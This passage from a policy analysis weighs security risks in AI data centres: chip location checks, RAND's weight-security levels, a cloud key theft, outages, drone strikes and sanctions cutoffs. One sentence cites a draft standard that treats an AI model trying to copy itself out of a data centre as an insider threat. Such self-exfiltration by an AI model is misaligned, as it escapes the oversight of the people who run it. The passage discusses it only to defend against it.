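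The American discussion gave Beijing a reason to ask about backdoors, but it was not evidence of one in chips that Nvidia had already sold. A buyer who distrusts the US government may still not accept Nvidia's assurance. A ping system run by an operator independent of both Nvidia and Washington could reassure some foreign buyers. But CSET's proposed operator would need BIS certification, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust it.

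### Remote users

If the Shenzhen company in the earlier example rented 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, it could train its model there while every chip passed a daily location check. The check would show that the chips were still in the declared data centre, but not who was using them.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly notes that a chip in Singapore could be part of Google's regional cloud or controlled by a Chinese shell company. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* concludes that a chip's location means little without such context. This is right about the remote-access rule, which depends on who the customer is. It goes too far for rules on selling chips, because the disappearance of 1,000 servers from Malaysia matters regardless of who was renting them.

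BIS would therefore have to combine location records with the customer checks it expects data centres to make, and those checks still depend on customers' honesty.

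## Whether concentration makes AI systems safer or more exposed

A thief can copy an AI model even when the chip running it has passed every location check and the customer renting the chip is honest. Supporters of regulating through a few large operators say that these companies can afford strong defences and that inspectors could visit all of them. Critics reply that a large operator is a more attractive target, and that one mistake there can affect customers all over the world.

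### What needs protecting, and from whom

Operators have to protect customers' data and the weights (learned parameters) of the models on their machines, and keep the service running. A spy wants to copy weights or data without anyone noticing, while a military attacker wants to stop the service. Software faults can also stop it, and a government with authority over the operator can order it to drop a customer.

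Stolen weights are the hardest loss to repair because, like published weights, they cannot be recalled. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), also covers an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre. They treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and expect many defences against foreign spies to work against it too.

### RAND's five levels

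In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company. They also set out five security levels. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers with the resources listed here.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
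|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in most routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

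A well-run company can reach Level 3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to 12 months.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or below level 3 in December 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The underlying assessments do not appear to be public, but in August Anthropic had acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers. It added that no leading developer had reached the required level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts leading AI companies at roughly level 3, and notes that Anthropic has adopted a few level 4 measures, such as running only approved programs.

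These ratings are for AI laboratories. No hyperscaler or neocloud appears to have published a level for its own data centres, although most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run in them. Large operators may well be able to afford strong defences, but there is little public evidence that they have built any that could stop a determined state.

### What level 5 would require

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would put the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Any system that handles the weights directly would sit in an enclave, a more tightly isolated part of that network, and each enclave would have to fit inside one building.

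The enclave would also have a physical limit on how much data could leave it. Suppose the limit is one megabyte a second. A thief who had broken every other defence would still need this long to send out the 2,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

Ordinary answers would still get through, because a thousand words of text is only about six kilobytes. But the large transfers needed to train across several buildings would exceed the limit, so under the draft they would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make distributed training infeasible. Their level 5 therefore favours large single sites.

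An operator cannot reach level 5 for training just by spending more. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and chipmakers generally do not design these protections to withstand physical attack. Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that an operator could build a level 5 site for running models with existing technology, if it accepted limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry.

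Large operators have a clear cost advantage. Suppose strong security takes 200 specialists who cost $400,000 each, or $80 million a year. That is $160 per chip for the operator with 500,000 H100s in the earlier example. For the operator with 2,000 chips, it is $40,000 per chip, more than three times what the chip earns. The small operator could avoid most of this cost by not hosting frontier models.

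### One stolen key

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the best-documented failure at a large cloud company. Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, obtained a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for its consumer email service. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. Because of a second flaw, its systems also accepted the key for business and government accounts.

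With that one key, the group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. It read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, and could do so only because it had paid extra for detailed access logs. When the board reported nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

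Critics of concentration can fairly cite this case, since customers who shared only a login system were exposed through it. The case also undermines the claim that wealthy companies defend themselves well, because the board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. But those controls also show that large providers can do better, so the case is stronger evidence against Microsoft's management at the time than against large companies in general.

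### Whether smaller operators do better

The little evidence that exists on small operators comes mostly from individual disasters. In August 2023 criminals encrypted the servers and backups of CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, and most of its customers lost everything they had stored there. In 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre run by OVHcloud, a French provider much smaller than the hyperscalers, and some customers had kept their backups on the same site.

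Governments that run their own machines can also keep too many services and files in one place. A fire in Daejeon in September 2025 shut down hundreds of South Korean government services and destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no outside backup.

Nobody appears to have published rates of theft or data loss for hyperscalers and neoclouds of comparable age and workload. Without those rates, the cost calculation is the best reason to expect small operators to be worse at stopping skilled thieves.

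Some of the most serious recent security lapses happened at an AI laboratory rather than a data-centre operator. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Better guards at Amazon's or Google's data centres would not have prevented this breach.

Sharing a site with other tenants adds another risk. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company could rent the server next to its target instead of hacking in from outside. This could happen at an operator of any size.

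### When software fails

Between June and October 2025, each of the three largest cloud providers had a failure that disrupted services worldwide. On 12 June, Google sent faulty policy data to its systems around the world within seconds, which crashed the program that checks customers' requests. On 20 October, an automated system at AWS deleted the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. The outage affected British banks, the messaging service Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft's Azure disrupted customers for about eight hours.

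None of these failures involved an attacker. If the same customers had been spread across 50 independent clouds, a mistake at one cloud would have affected far fewer customers. But there might have been more mistakes in total, because small companies have fewer engineers to find faults before release. Concentration clearly increases the number of services that stop at the same time, which matters most for hospitals and payment systems that rely on one another as a fallback.

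### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Several large Emirati banks reported disruptions.

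AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep operating if one fails. Iranian strikes put two of the three Emirati zones offline. All the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). This spacing helps protect customers against a fire but offers little protection in a war.

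A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Amazon's size helped because it could offer them 36 regions outside the Middle East, while a local operator with one building would have had no other site to offer.

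The damage was also less widespread than in the software outages, since the drones disabled particular buildings and AWS kept running elsewhere. Physical risk therefore depends mainly on how many sites an operator has and how far apart they are. A company can own a large share of the world's chips and still spread them over many countries.

AI developers have been concentrating capacity in huge campuses. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts, more than two and a half times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. The UAE is now considering a network of data centres around the country instead, according to a Reuters report cited in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The first gigawatt, which G42 is already building, would stay at the Abu Dhabi campus. Operators can also protect sites fairly cheaply by hanging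 nets to catch drones or jamming the drones' navigation, but air-defence systems and underground halls are expensive.

Besides the strikes in the Gulf, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October 2026, disrupting email, payments and navigation. Mint's *Decoded* notes that the sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which are hard for Russia to replace because of export controls. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* expects data centres to become targets for more adversaries who want to harm a rival.

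### How many copies to keep

Keeping a model's weights at several sites protects against missiles but gives thieves more places to try. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of destruction each year, and that events at one site don't affect the others.

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
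| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 9.6% | Practically zero |

The second copy removes nearly all the risk of losing the model, and each further copy mainly adds to the risk of theft. Real sites are not fully independent, as the two Emirati ones showed, so the second copy should be in another part of the world. It could also be an encrypted backup that isn't running on any chip, which would be easier to guard. A service with many users still needs several working copies to survive the loss of a site, so keeping its model secret still conflicts with keeping the service running.

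### The power to cut off a customer or a country

A government can also cause an outage on purpose. The case of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, mentioned earlier, is disputed, but others are clearer. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although India had not joined the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi.

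In 2019 the software company Adobe announced that it would close every account in Venezuela because of a US order aimed mainly at the Venezuelan government. Adobe reversed course after the US government gave it permission to continue. Companies have good reason to be overcautious, because breaking sanctions can cost them far more than losing some customers.

Concentration makes the US government's power to cut off another country's cloud services much stronger. Three American companies take 61% of cloud revenue, so ordering all three to stop serving a country could remove most of its cloud services. Smaller American providers would have to obey too, so a customer needs an alternative provider under another country's law. The same power lets a regulator stop a dangerous training run, so abolishing it would remove much of the benefit of regulating through cloud providers. The practical question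 is how to limit its use.

American safeguards are weak. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the court review that usually applies to federal agencies. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but the committee that decides is drawn from the same departments that put it there. EU sanctions are easier to challenge. In April 2024, the EU's General Court annulled early listings of two Russian businessmen, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, because the evidence was insufficient, although later listings kept them under sanctions.

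Published criteria would let customers know in advance what could lose them access, and would give providers less reason to cut off more customers than the law requires. Customers would also need a right to appeal to someone outside the agency that gave the order. In an emergency, the government could suspend service first and have a judge review the evidence within, say, 14 days. Some of that evidence would be secret, but judges with security clearance already handle such material.

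An independent reviewer could publish each year how many orders a government has given and how many it has later withdrawn. That would help protect whole countries, which may not be able to appeal in an American court.

A suspended customer should normally be able to retrieve its ordinary records, since a hospital's patients shouldn't lose their files over a sanctions dispute. But if a model was the reason for the suspension order, the provider would have to withhold that model's weights.

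### Duties that work in any market

| Threat | Effect of having fewer, larger operators | Duty that would help either way |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by criminals | Probably smaller risk | Level 3 wherever an operator hosts frontier models |
| Theft by a state | Unclear: better defences but a richer target | Isolated enclaves; outside tests |
| Break-in through a shared login system | More customers affected | Regular replacement of keys; free access logs |
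| Software failure | More services stop together | Gradual release of updates; a second provider for vital services |
| Attack on a building | Depends on the number and distance of sites | A backup in another region |
| Government cutoff | More customers affected | Published criteria, appeal and independent review |

The review board recommended that cloud providers give every customer access logs at no charge and disclose security incidents faster. Both measures are inexpensive, and the State Department's experience is good evidence that logs work. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so it is unclear who would investigate the next such failure.

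NIST, the US standards agency, is working on a common security baseline for AI data centers and has produced a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft is voluntary for private companies and divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners. Government contracts have often included NIST's earlier guidance, so the draft may matter more than its voluntary status suggests.

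Ordinary data-centre standards are poorly suited to AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that common monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in them, and that operators hesitate to shut down a suspicious system because idle chips are expensive. Requiring operators to isolate affected machines within a fixed time would make it harder for them to delay.

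Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the law should require AI laboratories to do much more, according to Free Press Journal. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher want Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision (*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The argument is strongest for security levels 4 and 5, because a company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency or see classified warnings about who is attacking it. Companies can reach level 3 without government help, so the government could require it of every company that holds frontier weights and give them about a year to comply.
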